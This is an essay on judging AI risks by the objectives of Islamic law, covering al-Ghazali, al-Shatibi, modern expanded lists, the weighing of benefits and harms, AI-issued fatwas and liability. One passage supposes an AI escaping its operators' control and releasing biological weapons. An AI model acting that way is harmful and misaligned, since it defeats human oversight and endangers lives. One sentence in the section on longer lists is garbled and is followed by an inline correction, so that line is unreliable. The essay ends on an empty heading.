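# Judging AI risks by the higher objectives of Islamic law (maqasid al-sharia)

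## The five objectives of Islamic law and where they come from

The objectives of Islamic law (maqasid al-sharia) are the purposes that Muslim jurists believe the law serves. The classical list has five: the preservation of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, a Persian jurist and theologian who died in 1111, gave the list the form that later jurists repeated, and Abu Ishaq al-Shatibi, a jurist of Granada who died in 1388, built a general theory around it. Interest in the theory revived in the twentieth century. Muslim scholars now apply the objectives to banking, genetic engineering, human rights and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

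Suppose a government that takes Islamic law seriously has to decide whether to license a powerful AI system. The system could speed up the search for new medicines, but it could also help someone design a poison, and millions of people would come to rely on it for advice. Neither the Quran nor the Sunna (the recorded words and example of the Prophet Muhammad) deals with such a system. Believers hold that these two sources convey the sharia, the law as God intends it. Jurists interpret the sources to produce fiqh, the human understanding of the law, which is fallible and differs from school to school. If the government asks a qualified scholar, the answer is a fatwa, which carries the scholar's authority but, unlike a court's judgment, is not binding.

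The scholar's most familiar tool is analogy (qiyas). A jurist takes a case that the sources settle, identifies the feature that explains the ruling, called the effective cause (illa), and extends the ruling to any new case with the same feature. Yaqeen Institute's *A Sober Second Thought* gives the example of someone who sets a 7 p.m. curfew in winter because it is dark. The curfew doesn't forbid going out at 7 p.m. in summer, when it is still light. With an AI system, the settled case is hard to find. A jurist could liken the system to a weapon, a hired worker or a book that mixes truth and error, and each comparison would lead to a different ruling.

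A scholar who reasons from the objectives asks how the licence would affect the things the law exists to preserve. Texts still matter, because jurists know the objectives from them, but no single text has to fit the case. The Egyptian-born jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi reasoned this way in a fatwa on organ donation, which Mohammad Hashim Kamali (2021) presents as a worked case in *History and Jurisprudence of the Maqāṣid*. Opponents of donation cited a verse against self-destruction and a saying of the Prophet that one Muslim's blood, property and honour are inviolable to another. Supporters answered that a transplant may save the recipient's life with little harm to the donor, and that the old fear that the donor would die from the operation is no longer justified. Al-Qaradawi sided with the supporters, on condition that skilled physicians operate. Kamali distinguishes the ruling's purpose, saving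 life, from its means, transferring an organ. A licence with safety conditions would be structured in much the same way.

The harms that such a licence might bring include existential risk and epistemic harm. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and used biological weapons on people would pose such a risk. Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability to know, reason and judge, whether by deception, manipulation or dependence. A student who relies on a chatbot for every argument until she can no longer build one herself has suffered epistemic harm. Whether existential risk belongs under the objective of protecting life, and epistemic harm under that of protecting intellect, depends partly on how jurists arrived at those two objectives.

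### Purposes inferred from penalties

The list began as a by-product of work on analogy. Al-Ghazali's teacher al-Juwayni (died 1085) wanted to know which rulings a jurist may extend to new cases, so he had to sort rulings by their purpose. *Imam al-Shatibi's Theory of the Higher Objectives and Intents of Islamic Law*, by the Moroccan scholar Ahmad al-Raysuni, traces this sorting in detail. Al-Juwayni starts with five classes and ends, in effect, with three ranks of interest: necessities, needs and refinements. He could not explain some rulings this way, such as the number of bows in each prayer or the choice of month for the fast, and he allowed no analogy from those. Almost in passing, he observed that retribution for murder preserves life, that the punishments for sexual offences preserve chastity, and that the amputation of a thief's hand protects property.

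Al-Ghazali turned the observation into a method. He looked at what the law forbids and punishes most severely, and inferred what it protects. In an earlier book, *Shifa al-Ghalil*, he inferred four objectives this way: life from retribution for murder, intellect from the ban on wine, chastity from the ban on adultery, and property from the penalty for theft. He treated religion separately, as a spiritual interest. In *al-Mustasfa*, his mature work on legal theory, he moved religion to the top of the list and supported it with the same kind of evidence, citing the death penalty for apostasy and the punishment of those who spread heretical innovations. He also replaced chastity with progeny. Many later jurists wrote "lineage" instead, and al-Raysuni thinks the change was for the worse. Preserving progeny requires that people have children, whereas preserving lineage requires that people know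 whose children they are.

The list then became the measure of benefit (maslaha) and harm (mafsada). In the passage of *al-Mustasfa* that Islam101's *Al-Ghazali on Sharia* gives in English and Arabic, whatever advances the protection of the five is a benefit, and whatever fails to protect them is corruption. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. A company's profit from an AI system is not yet a benefit in al-Ghazali's sense; someone has to show which objective it serves. He was strict about this. As al-Raysuni quotes him, a supposed benefit that preserves no objective known from the Quran, the Sunna or the consensus of the community is invalid. A benefit that does preserve one counts even where no particular text supports it, and jurists call it an unrestricted interest. (Al-Ghazali's own test case, an enemy army that advances behind Muslim captives, shows how tightly he meant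 to hold the door.)

Al-Ghazali also claimed that no religion or law that aims at human welfare could fail to protect these five. Al-Raysuni points out that al-Ghazali ascribes this style of argument to the Mutazilites, theologians who held that reason can tell good from evil without revelation, but soon afterwards argues the same way himself about intoxicants. Even if he was inconsistent, the argument is useful. If any sensible legislator would recognise an objective, its proof does not depend wholly on a penalty, and a Muslim jurist can share it with people who do not accept the Quran.

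Jurists exposed a weakness in the inference from penalties when they began to argue about a sixth objective. The law sets a penalty for slander, so by al-Ghazali's method honour should be on the list too. Ibn al-Subki (died 1370) added it, and al-Shawkani (died 1834) defended the addition on the ground that sensible people would give up life and wealth before honour. (Kamali credits the idea to al-Qarafi, who died in 1285, but al-Raysuni reads al-Qarafi as only reporting what others had said.) The Tunisian jurist Muhammad al-Tahir Ibn Ashur (died 1973) rejected the argument because he saw no necessary link between a fixed penalty and a necessity, and he ranked honour among the needs. Kamali observes that slander and wine-drinking carry lighter punishments than the other offences, which would suggest that the values behind them belong to the second rank. For wine that value is intellect, which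 Kamali elsewhere counts among the five necessities, as others do. He does not resolve this tension, and any argument for protecting human judgement that rests entirely on the wine penalty has the same problem.

Al-Ghazali never declared the list complete. Al-Amidi (died 1233) did, but he qualified the claim, writing that observation shows that "for the most part" no essential aim lies beyond the five.

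### Al-Shatibi's system

Al-Shatibi drew the objectives from a broader range of texts. In *al-Muwafaqat* he relies mainly on induction, gathering many passages that each prove little but together prove a great deal. In an example of his that Kamali cites, the Quran never states that God enacted the law for people's benefit, but a reader who takes the relevant passages together can hardly doubt it. Al-Shatibi looked for the five objectives in the same way and found their roots in the chapters revealed at Mecca, before the Prophet's community in Medina had a penal law. For life, he cited the verse against taking a life that God has made sacred and the one about the infant girl buried alive. He treated intellect at this stage as part of life, and held that the ban on wine, revealed later at Medina, completed its protection. His case therefore does not depend on the penalties, although he still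 cites them.

He defines necessities as the things without which worldly affairs fall into disorder, corruption and loss of life, and people forfeit salvation in the next world (translated in AbdulHameed Badmas Yusuf, *On the Limitation and Openendedness of the Shari'ah's Necessary Universals*, 2016). The law of retribution for murder, for example, serves a necessity. Needs are interests whose neglect causes hardship but not collapse. To prevent such hardship, a traveller may shorten the prayers and postpone the fast, and a buyer may pay now for goods that the seller delivers later, although the law would not otherwise tolerate the uncertainty in such a sale. Refinements improve conduct and make life more seemly; Kamali's examples include clean clothes for prayer and the advice to avoid raw garlic before the Friday congregation.

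Al-Shatibi explained how the ranks work together. A lesser interest exists to complete a greater one, so nobody may insist on it to the point of destroying what it completes. If jurists demanded sales with no uncertainty, for example, very little trade would remain. He also held that the lower ranks protect the necessities, surrounding them like the margin of a protected pasture. A shepherd who grazes his flock along the margin will sooner or later find it inside the pasture, and someone who neglects every need and refinement likewise puts the necessities at risk.

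An interest's rank can also change with circumstances. Kamali points out that a lease is a need for one tenant, but a society in which nobody could lease anything would lack a necessity. Jasser Auda's *How do we realise Maqasid Al Shariah in the Shariah* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a global economic crisis turns trade from a need into a necessity. For this reason, some jurists prefer to picture the interests as overlapping circles instead of a ladder. An AI system therefore has no rank of its own, and a jurist would have to ask which interest is at stake, for how many people and in what conditions.

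Al-Shatibi's other lasting distinction is between securing an objective's existence and guarding it from loss. The law secures an objective by establishing and nurturing it, and guards it by blocking whatever would destroy it. In al-Raysuni's summary, this includes blocking anticipated dangers as well as present ones. Al-Furqan Foundation's *The Fundamentals Principles of the Science of Maqāšid* likewise includes anticipated harm in its definition of seeking benefit. Most of the examples below come from al-Raysuni's account of al-Shatibi, and the rest come from Kamali.

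| Objective | Rules that secure its existence | Rules that guard it from loss |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Belief, prayer, alms | Jihad, punishment of apostasy, ban on innovations in religion |
| Life | Food, drink, clothing, shelter | Retribution for murder |
| Intellect | Pursuit of knowledge, education | Ban on wine and the penalty for drinking it |
| Lineage | Marriage | Penalties for adultery |
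| Property | Work, trade, growth of wealth | Penalty for theft, compensation for loss |

The classical texts treat intellect mostly in terms of preventing its loss. Al-Shatibi offers little beyond keeping away what corrupts the mind, and the example of education comes from Kamali. The left-hand column matters for AI because it means the objectives can count in favour of a technology. A system that finds a cure or teaches a child to read could serve life or intellect on the side of existence, even as it threatens them on the side of loss. Kamali reports that al-Shatibi's broad understanding of benefit included the interests of future generations.

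Few jurists took this up for some five centuries. The introduction to an English translation of the first volume, *Al-Muwāfaqāt fī Uṣūl al-Sharīʽa, volume I*, says the work was barely noticed until legal reformers found it in the last hundred years or so. Kamali retells the story of a doctoral student at al-Azhar, the great Sunni university in Cairo, who in the late 1960s had to replace the word *maqasid* in his thesis title with a blander synonym because some of his examiners still distrusted it.

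### The longer lists

Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328) had already treated the objectives as an open list rather than a fixed five and, by Kamali's account, added keeping contracts, the ties of kinship, the rights of neighbours and trustworthiness, among others. The modern expansion owes more to Ibn Ashur, whose *Treatise on Maqasid al-Shariah* appeared in English in 2006. He recast the preservation of lineage as the preservation of the family system, and the protection of true belief as freedom of belief. He also added freedom, equality, rights, civility, orderliness and natural disposition as separate objectives.

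The objective of preserving religion kept its name, but the change in its meaning from true belief to freedom of belief is large. Al-Ghazali's evidence for this objective was the execution of apostates, and it is hard to see how a law could pursue freedom of belief and keep that penalty. The meaning of preserving life has also changed. Al-Furqan Foundation's *An examination of human rights resolutions with respect to Islamic law objectives* quotes a passage of Quran commentary in which Ibn Ashur counts independence, freedom and sound living conditions as life.

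Ibn Ashur required any proposed objective to be certain, evident, general in its reach and clearly bounded. Kamali finds that good governance, peace and sustainable development all meet these criteria in principle, though people will continue to disagree about what each involves. The criteria may therefore be less selective than Ibn Ashur hoped.

Jasser Auda, a contemporary scholar of the objectives, wants to change their focus as well as their number. In *What are Maqāṣid al-Shariah?*, Auda (2025) keeps the three ranks and lists six necessities, including honour. He thinks the classical theory put too much weight on protection, and according to the Indonesian study *Maqāshid Syarī'ah Jasser Auda*, he moves the emphasis from protection and preservation to development and human rights. In *Maqasid Al Shariah as Philosophy of Islamic Law*, he borrows from systems theory, the study of how parts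 work together as purposeful wholes, and makes the objectives the philosophy of Islamic law. Al-Qaradawi proposed adding human dignity, freedom, social welfare and human fraternity. Kamali proposes adding economic development and research in science and technology, because he thinks the standing of Muslims in the world depends on them. If he is right, people could argue that licensing an AI laboratory serves an objective before anyone had examined what its systems do.

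Abd al-Majid al-Najjar added the environment in a similar way. He argued in 2006 that five objectives cannot meet modern conditions, and also added the social fabric and humanity's natural disposition. Yusuf reports that his list includes the preservation of the human species as well. Gamal Eldin Attia listed twenty-four objectives, divided among the individual, the family, the Muslim community and humanity as a whole. His objectives for humanity include world peace and the international protection of human rights but not survival, though he lists progeny "or species" under the family.

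Yusuf thinks nearly all of these additions are unnecessary. He treats them as means to the five objectives or complements of them, and sorts them back under the old headings, with the environment going under property. He argues that the political strength of the Muslim community is a need rather than a necessity, because the community has been weak and divided for centuries and Muslims still live and practise their religion. The test he applies there is close to bare survival. Freedom and development would also fail it, and perhaps so would much of what the classical jurists meant by property.

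The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane attacks from another side, and his objection seems to me-free headings the hardest to sort away.

*(The last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane attacks from another side.")*

He objects that the five objectives are not separate. Protecting property depends on protecting intellect, for instance, and protecting religion is hard to distinguish from protecting the sharia as a whole. He would rank moral and spiritual values first and bodily ones last. Yusuf replies that Islamic ethics already belongs under religion. That may be true, but it rather supports the objection that religion is too broad to be one of five objectives.

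### Whether an objective can ground a ruling

Jurists also disagree about how an objective can be used. The Zahiris, a literalist school, accepted a purpose only where a text states it, while most jurists also reasoned from effective causes. *New Trends in Islamic Legal Theory* (Opwis, 2017) describes how jurists traditionally tied the objectives to al-Ghazali's definition of benefit and used them within analogy and legal precepts. Some recent scholars want to give the objectives a larger role. The abstract of the paper's Turkish translation (2020) raises the possibility that their readings could change the four classical sources of law, which are the Quran, the Sunna, consensus and analogy.

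The modern camps draw on medieval jurists. In an earlier study, Opwis found that the first reformers leaned towards al-Tufi (died 1316), who gave benefit very wide scope in determining the law, while later jurists preferred either al-Shatibi's holistic approach or al-Ghazali's restrictive one. Al-Shatibi is hard to place in any one camp. Abderrazzaq (2018) describes how he attacked scholars who issued fatwas from isolated texts without regard to the objectives, a habit he associated with the Kharijites, a violent sect of early Islam. But he also held, as Kamali notes, that neglecting a clear text goes against the Lawgiver's objective.

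The Syrian scholar Muhammad Said Ramadan al-Buti feared that appeals to the law's purposes would replace the disciplined doctrines of the law schools with concessions to desire. Islamic Law Blog's *Is Islamic Purposivism (maqāṣid al-sharīʿa) a Thinly-Disguised Form of Utilitarianism?* (2019) discusses his worry alongside that of academic critics, who see such appeals as utilitarianism in Islamic terms. It grants that dubious appeals to purpose are everywhere, but does not accept that this proves the critics right.

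In a lecture on the Al-Salam Institute's website, the speaker argues that Muslims obey a command because God gave it, and that any benefit is a separate matter. Pork, for example, would still be forbidden even if someone removed every health hazard from it. The speaker accepts learning from non-Muslims and adopting sensible rules from elsewhere, but objects to calling such rules Islamic just because they serve an objective.

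The pork example is a good argument against using an objective to cancel an existing ruling. It has less force where no ruling exists, as seems to be the case with the AI licence. There, even al-Ghazali's restrictive theory lets a jurist act on a benefit that no text names, if it preserves an objective known from the sources. Only the question of authority remains from the lecturer's complaint, since a government could adopt the same safety rules as ordinary prudence and claim nothing more for them.

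Kamali favours basing rulings on the objectives, but he complains that people declare ideas they like to be objectives. He also says that the objectives supply values, not finished rulings. He would let a scholar base a ruling on them only if the scholar has a command of both the objectives and traditional legal theory. For public policy, he would want a learned council to approve the objective first.

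## How benefits and harms are weighed under the objectives

A scholar with the learning Kamali asks for still has to decide what to do when an AI system serves one objective and damages another, or both serves and damages the same one. Jurists call the method for this the jurisprudence of balancing (fiqh al-muwazanat). *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, by AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (Yaqeen Institute, June 2026), gives the fullest recent account of the method for AI. Two of the five authors, Suleiman Hani and Umer Khan, are religious scholars. The other three trained in engineering or computing, though Mohamed AbuTaleb has also worked as an imam.

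They want to judge AI while companies are still designing it, because they think Muslim scholars addressed the harms of social media only after people had formed their habits, when the scholars could do little more than advise on limiting the damage. Judging AI that early requires a way to turn an objective as general as the preservation of intellect into something an engineer could build.

### From general objectives to design rules

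The objectives are applied to AI at three levels. The first consists of the general objectives, such as preserving intellect, which are too broad to regulate an algorithm. At the second level, scholars and technologists together derive from these the objectives for a single domain, an idea that AbuTaleb and colleagues trace to Ibn Ashur. Their example for generative AI is that a system should transparently support the user's own thinking and should not deceptively replace human moral reasoning. The third level is the intent behind each design rule. Such rules might require a system to disclose its limitations or to refer personal religious questions to a qualified human scholar. If the rules work, they secure a benefit that al-Ghazali would recognise as one, because it serves an identifiable objective.

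Each step from a general objective to a specific rule involves a choice, however. Someone could start from the same objective of preserving intellect and decide that AI systems should give accurate answers to as many people as possible, which would lead to fewer referrals and shorter warnings. The general objective does not determine which of the two domain objectives is right. Working from objectives to rules is still useful, because a rule with a stated purpose can be checked against that purpose. If users read the disclosure and trust the system as much as before, the rule has not achieved its purpose.

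*Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability*, an article on civil liability for synthetic media, takes a more restrictive view. Like Kamali, it holds that the objectives do not supply finished rules. To become law, they usually need a statute or, where only the sharia applies, a collective fatwa.

Besides the objectives, AbuTaleb and colleagues rely on existing rulings, which they treat as red lines: if an act is clearly forbidden, weighing its benefits against its harms cannot make it permissible. They also warn non-specialists against drawing conclusions from the method alone, and specialists against using it without the wider scholarship.

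The exemption for clear prohibitions is absolute for some acts, but others can be weighed in cases of necessity. Ibn Taymiyya weighed forbidden acts in a chapter that al-Haj (2025) translates with a commentary in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods*. A starving person, for example, must eat carrion because the benefit of staying alive outweighs the harm. Al-Haj's preface separates acts that remain forbidden even under duress, such as murder and rape, from acts such as drinking wine or lying, which can become permissible or even obligatory to avoid a greater harm.

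Few uses of AI are clearly prohibited. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, the juristic body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* in Doha in 2025. The resolution starts from the position that developing and using AI is permissible, and it attaches six conditions. These include a lawful purpose, protection of rights, honesty about how people use the technology, and a requirement that AI bring benefit and prevent harm. Most disputed systems bring some benefit and some harm, and the resolution gives no procedure for judging them.

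### Three kinds of conflict

AbuTaleb and colleagues sort the conflicts into three kinds, as Ibn Taymiyya did. In the simplest, two benefits compete, as when a Muslim school can afford either an AI tutor that would improve its students' results or a tool that would help preserve Arabic. They would put an obligation before a recommended act, and a benefit to many people before a benefit to few. They also say that communal duties, which some members of a community can discharge for everyone, generally outweigh individual duties when resources are short. In Ibn Taymiyya's examples, however, individual duties come first. He puts supporting one's family ahead of spending on jihad, so long as jihad is only a communal duty, and he puts one's parents ahead of it too. A school board that followed him might pay its teachers' overdue wages before buying either system.

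In the second kind of conflict, every option does harm and the jurist looks for the least harmful. The Prophet advised against rebuilding the Kaaba on its original foundations because doing so might have shaken the faith of recent converts, even though it would have been better in religious terms. Facial recognition is an example from AI. Police say it helps them find missing children and prevent terrorism, but China has used mass surveillance to persecute the Uyghurs. A Muslim-majority country that bans the technology may hamper legitimate security work, and one that allows it risks abuse.

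The third kind, in which one system produces both a benefit and a harm, is the most common with AI. The authors take as their model the verse on wine and gambling (Quran 2:219), which says that both have some benefit but that their sin is greater. They conclude that Islamic law can weigh different kinds of benefit and harm against each other and reach a definite answer. The verse supports that conclusion, but in it God has done the weighing and announces the result. It doesn't show a jurist how to weigh, say, the scholars a Muslim teenager discovers through a social media feed against the hours she loses to it.

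Facial recognition could just as easily have been classed as the third kind of conflict. The paper itself calls finding missing children a benefit, and losing that benefit counts as a harm only when the ban is described as a loss to security. Almost any forgone benefit can be redescribed as a harm in this way, and the choice of description matters because jurists often apply a particular maxim to the third kind of conflict.

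### Whether preventing harm always comes first

According to the maxim, preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefit. AbuTaleb and colleagues consider this particularly relevant to AI. They would prevent a system from exposing children to harmful content even if that meant forgoing improvements it could make to education.

Taken literally, the maxim would forbid too much, including surgery, since a surgeon harms every patient she cuts open. When something brings both benefit and harm, Ibn Taymiyya's rule is that the stronger side prevails. He notes that people call rain in a drought a mercy, even though some will use the harvest to strengthen their injustice. But he rejects impure medicine, because other treatments exist and the cure is uncertain. In both cases he weighs the harm against the benefit, as in the wine verse, where the sin is described as *greater* than the benefit.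 This weighing would be unnecessary if avoiding harm automatically came first.

The maxim makes better sense as a rule for close cases, where the benefit does not clearly exceed the harm. Read this way, it does not settle the AI tutor example. A jurist would want to know how many children see the harmful content, how bad it is, and how much the other children learn.

Ibn Taymiyya also helps somewhat with the problem of redescription. He says that omitting a good deed entails harm if the deed was obligatory. A community that owes its children an education would therefore harm them by withholding the only teacher they could have, while a family that declines a slightly better app would only miss a benefit. The distinction is workable, but it shifts the argument to what the community owes.

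Jurists have not settled how far the maxim applies to AI. The agenda for the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America's *22nd Annual Imams' Conference* in August 2026 includes the question of whether the maxim covers building AI that people can use for both lawful and forbidden purposes.

### The five conditions

AbuTaleb and colleagues set five conditions for weighing benefits and harms properly. All five have roots in classical legal theory, but they acknowledge that organising them into this list is contemporary. Another scholar could divide the weighing into different conditions without breaking with the tradition.

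The scholar must first know the objectives and the maxims. This means asking, for example, how a medical diagnostic system serves life and how AI-generated lessons affect the intellect.

Next, the scholar checks whether the effective cause of an older ruling is present in the new case. For AI systems, the scholar would look at how far a system decides for itself, how predictable its outputs are, whether its behaviour changes as it learns, and whether it can produce results that its programmer neither intended nor could foresee.

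Al-Haj notes that the Maliki and Hanbali schools traditionally forbade treatment with impure substances, while later scholars from both, including Ibn Ashur, allowed it where the patient definitely needs the medicine and has no alternative. In his view, they agreed on the law, which lets a starving person eat carrion because it preserves life, but disagreed about whether medicine preserves life too. Earlier jurists doubted that it did because they saw physicians make frequent mistakes. Later jurists had seen what modern medicine could do, and al-Haj cites insulin and some antibiotics as treatments whose effect is close to certain. If he is right, a ruling against an unreliable technology can lapse as the technology improves, with no change in the principle behind it.

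The third condition is to know the facts, which for AI means engaging with technical and empirical research. The paper's first example is the claim that language models work by matching statistical patterns, without true comprehension. How a model produces its answers is a factual question, but whether that process amounts to comprehension is partly a philosophical one. A scholar who treats both as factual has already taken a position on the philosophical question before weighing benefits and harms.

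Under the fourth condition, the scholar looks beyond the immediate effects. An AI tutor may teach well this year but eventually displace teachers or leave children unable to think independently. The paper also places blocking the means under this condition, which can justify restricting a system before the harm is certain.

Finally, the scholar prioritizes issues according to how many people they affect, how severe and certain the consequences are, and what alternatives exist. The authors suggest that seminaries keep a public docket of AI questions, ordered by urgency. They do not say which factor should take priority when two conflict.

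IslamiCity's *Fiqh of Choice*, by Sayyed Mohamed Muhsin, gives an order for weighing options. A scholar compares them by legal status, then by the rank of the interest, then by the objective it serves, with religion first and property last. If the options are still tied, the scholar considers whether the effect is general or specific, how many people it affects, and how long it lasts. This order gives definite answers, but some are strange. A benefit to one person's life would outrank a benefit to the property of a million, because the number of people matters only after a tie. Muhsin also says that likelihood matters above all of these. On a literal reading, a certain refinement would outrank a doubtful necessity, and a jurist could hardly ever restrict anything because of a forecast. He presumably means that a scholar should discount an interest according to how doubtful it is, but he doesn't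 say by how much.

### The case of AI-issued fatwas

The method is tested on AI-issued fatwas, starting with their benefits. Qualified scholars are scarce among the world's about 1.9 billion Muslims, especially in countries where Muslims are a minority. An AI system can fit its answer to the questioner's school of law, location and level of knowledge, which an online archive of fatwas cannot. It can also help scholars search a huge legal literature, and give consistent answers where scholars already agree.

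Among the harms, AbuTaleb and colleagues worry most about misapplied law. Evaluations in 2024 found that AI tools for general legal research hallucinated in 17 to 34 per cent of cases. The researchers accept that newer models rarely invent citations, but say the models still misread a case's context or cite precedents that do not apply. Such errors are harder to spot than an invented source. AbuTaleb and colleagues add that a machine has no spiritual insight into the person asking, that its training data may bias its treatment of Islamic law towards secular assumptions, and that it bypasses the long study and licensing by teachers that qualify a scholar.

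They then apply the five conditions in turn.

| Condition | Finding on AI-issued fatwas |
|---|---|
| Objectives and maxims | Accurate religious guidance protects a necessity; easier access to it is a refinement |
| Verifying the effective cause | A machine can transmit existing rulings but cannot reason its way to new ones |
| Knowing the facts | Models have become highly accurate, but they remain opaque, and developers can alter them overnight |
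| Considering consequences | People may stop consulting living scholars, and religious understanding may drift towards whatever dominates online |
| Setting priorities | AI can assist human scholars, so there is no need for it to replace them |

The final rule forbids AI to issue fatwas by itself, to produce new legal reasoning, or to apply general rules to someone's personal circumstances. It allows AI to retrieve and pass on settled knowledge, to help qualified scholars with research, and to teach basic principles with clear disclaimers and regular review by scholars. For example, a chatbot could tell a user that travellers may shorten their prayers, but it should refer her to a scholar if she asks whether her own weekly trip to another city counts as travel. A committee of scholars and technical experts should evaluate any such tool before a Muslim organisation adopts it. *The Shariah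 Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, a note from the Malaysian university UMK, similarly allows AI to support a mufti (a scholar who issues fatwas) but never to replace one.

### Whether access is only a refinement

Most of the case follows from the first row of the table, which classes access as a refinement and the integrity of religion as a necessity. The classical ranking puts necessities above refinements, so the other conditions only add support. The paper argues for this ranking on the grounds that a delayed fatwa may be inconvenient but rarely threatens a community's faith, whereas erroneous guidance undermines the religion's foundation.

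But the case study also states, in its list of benefits, that for many Muslims in places without scholars, the practical alternative to guidance from AI is no guidance at all. Going without an answer is worse than waiting for one. Suppose a woman in a town with no scholar wants to know whether the words her husband shouted in a quarrel have ended their marriage. Until she finds out, she does not know whether she may go on living with him. This kind of hardship makes an interest a need, which ranks between a refinement and a necessity. The case study goes straight from refinements to necessities and does not consider needs.

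The comparison also uses different scales. It weighs a single late fatwa against the spread of error through a whole religion, but a single wrong fatwa, like a single late one, rarely threatens a community's faith. Comparing total effects would mean weighing widespread error against widespread ignorance, and people without guidance make mistakes too.

The outcome depends on whether access to guidance ranks as a need or a necessity. If it is a need, the necessity on the other side still comes first in IslamiCity's order, and the ban stands. But al-Shatibi counted prayer and alms among the things that secure the existence of religion, and a convert with nobody to teach her cannot perform them properly. For her, some access to guidance looks like a necessity. Both sides then have the same rank and serve the same objective, so the decision depends on scope, numbers, duration and likelihood. A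 jurist would need to know how many people have no scholar, how often AI systems mislead them, and what they would do otherwise. The paper provides none of this information.

The authors could reply that their rule is less strict than their argument. It lets a chatbot teach the convert how to pray, since that is settled knowledge. People who can use a chatbot can often also write to a scholar abroad, who may answer sooner if AI speeds up the research. For many people, "delay" would then be the right word. The wife in the example would still have to wait, perhaps for a long time if scholars are as scarce as the authors say.

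Their better argument for the ban is about accountability and doesn't depend on ranks. A scholar who issues a fatwa forms an intention, can explain the reasoning, and answers for it before God and the community. No one is accountable for a model's output in that way. AMJA asks in its agenda whether even 98 per cent accuracy matters if no human is accountable, and on this argument it would not. But then the case for the ban doesn't rest on weighing benefits against harms, since no amount of benefit could make a machine accountable.

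The part of the ban that depends on the errors of current models could lapse, as the ruling on impure medicine did, if models became accurate enough. The argument from accountability would still apply however accurate they became, but it shows only that a machine's answer is not a fatwa. It doesn't show that someone with no scholar to ask would be wrong to act on the answer, as she might act on something she read in a book.

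### Who answers for harm

AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the same idea of accountability to the law of liability (daman), which separates guilt before God from the duty to compensate. Someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's window must pay for it but has not sinned. A person can also sin without owing compensation, or sin and owe it.

The paper sets out three principles of liability. A person who causes harm directly is liable even if the act was lawful. A person who causes harm indirectly is liable only if the act was impermissible and firmly linked to the harm. When one person causes the harm directly and another indirectly, the direct actor is usually liable, unless the harm cannot reasonably be traced to that person.

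An AI system fits neither role. It has no will or moral agency, so it cannot bear legal responsibility (taklif). The authors treat it as a tool and hold the people who design, deploy or use it responsible for the harm it causes. They reject comparisons with a small child who breaks something in a shop or a trained dog that hurts someone, because a developer can constrain a model with guardrails, checks on its output, or a requirement that a human approve its actions. They prefer the precedent of the physician. According to a saying of the Prophet that many scholars accept as a basis for rulings, anyone who practises medicine without being known as a practitioner, and causes harm, is liable.

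Because only a human can be the direct cause of harm, a company cannot blame its product, but liability does not always fall on the company. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, follows the advice and injures himself. The last human to act was the man himself. To hold the developer liable as an indirect cause, a jurist would have to show that it was impermissible to release the system in that form. The paper argues that it is impermissible where a company knowingly exposes people to foreseeable harm. However, every company that releases a popular medical chatbot can foresee some harm, so the jurist must again weigh benefits against harms to decide whether the risk was justified.

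The paper's premise that developers can constrain a model's behaviour by design is also less secure than it sounds, because the paper elsewhere describes models as black boxes whose own creators cannot fully explain them. The two claims could be reconciled by placing the fault in the decision to deploy an opaque system where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital that lets an untested model set doses is at fault whether or not anybody can explain a particular dose. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is a harder case, because there may be no impermissible act behind it and so no indirect cause to hold liable.

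Other bodies have left much of this open. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy recommended studying whether AI could have legal personality, which the position in the Yaqeen paper would presumably rule out. AMJA's agenda includes the question of how to divide liability among developers, companies, sellers, owners and users, with self-driving accidents, medical misdiagnosis and purchases by AI agents as example cases. *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* reports that, as of 2026, there was no collective fatwa on civil liability for moral harm from deepfakes.

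### What the method leaves to judgement

The method gives its clearest answers when a jurist doesn't have to weigh benefits against harms. Ibn Taymiyya's chapter concerns goods and evils that nobody can separate. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that most AI applications are like this, yet their own rule on fatwas separates much of the good from the harm by keeping the search and the teaching and removing the personal rulings. Benefits and harms are easier to separate in software than in wine. Before weighing a system's benefits against its harms, a jurist can ask whether a redesign would keep most of the benefits without the harms, which would leave very little to weigh.

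When a benefit cannot be separated from a harm, the method works best if one interest clearly ranks above the other. The classical debate about enemies who use captives as shields shows how easily agreement can break down. According to Ibn Taymiyya, jurists agreed that Muslims may attack, even if this kills the captives, when they cannot otherwise repel harm from themselves. He says jurists disagreed about cases where Muslims face no such harm but cannot carry on the war without killing the captives.

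The licence for a powerful AI system is a harder case than the fatwas. The medicines and the poison both affect life, which ranks as a necessity, so the ranking cannot decide between them. Under the method, the jurist rightly considers how many people each outcome would affect and how likely it is. But the method does not specify how to weigh a probable cure for thousands against an improbable poisoning of millions.

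Ibn Taymiyya held that when a sincere, God-fearing believer has studied all the evidence and still finds no reason to prefer one act to another, an inclination of his heart towards one of them is a valid indication for him, though not a source of law that binds in every case. A government that has to give a company reasons for turning it down could not rely on such an inclination.

Critics see such gaps as part of a wider fault. *A scientometric study of Maqasid al-shariah research* reports complaints that reasoning from the objectives is too subjective and leads to arbitrary decisions. The fatwa case partly supports these complaints, because it depends heavily on the word "refinement", which is defended in a single sentence. But that step is written down, so readers can find and dispute it, which they could not do if the fatwa had only announced its conclusion.

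For social questions, IslamiCity requires consultation and collective reasoning, and AbuTaleb and colleagues want a standing consortium of Muslim scholars, technologists and lawyers to set standards and audit AI systems. A group is more likely than one scholar to notice when a rank is missing or a comparison is mismatched, provided its members know the people whose interests they are ranking. The people who would lose most from a ban on AI fatwas live far from any scholar, and would probably be far from the consortium too.

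## What scholars in Qatar have proposed for AI

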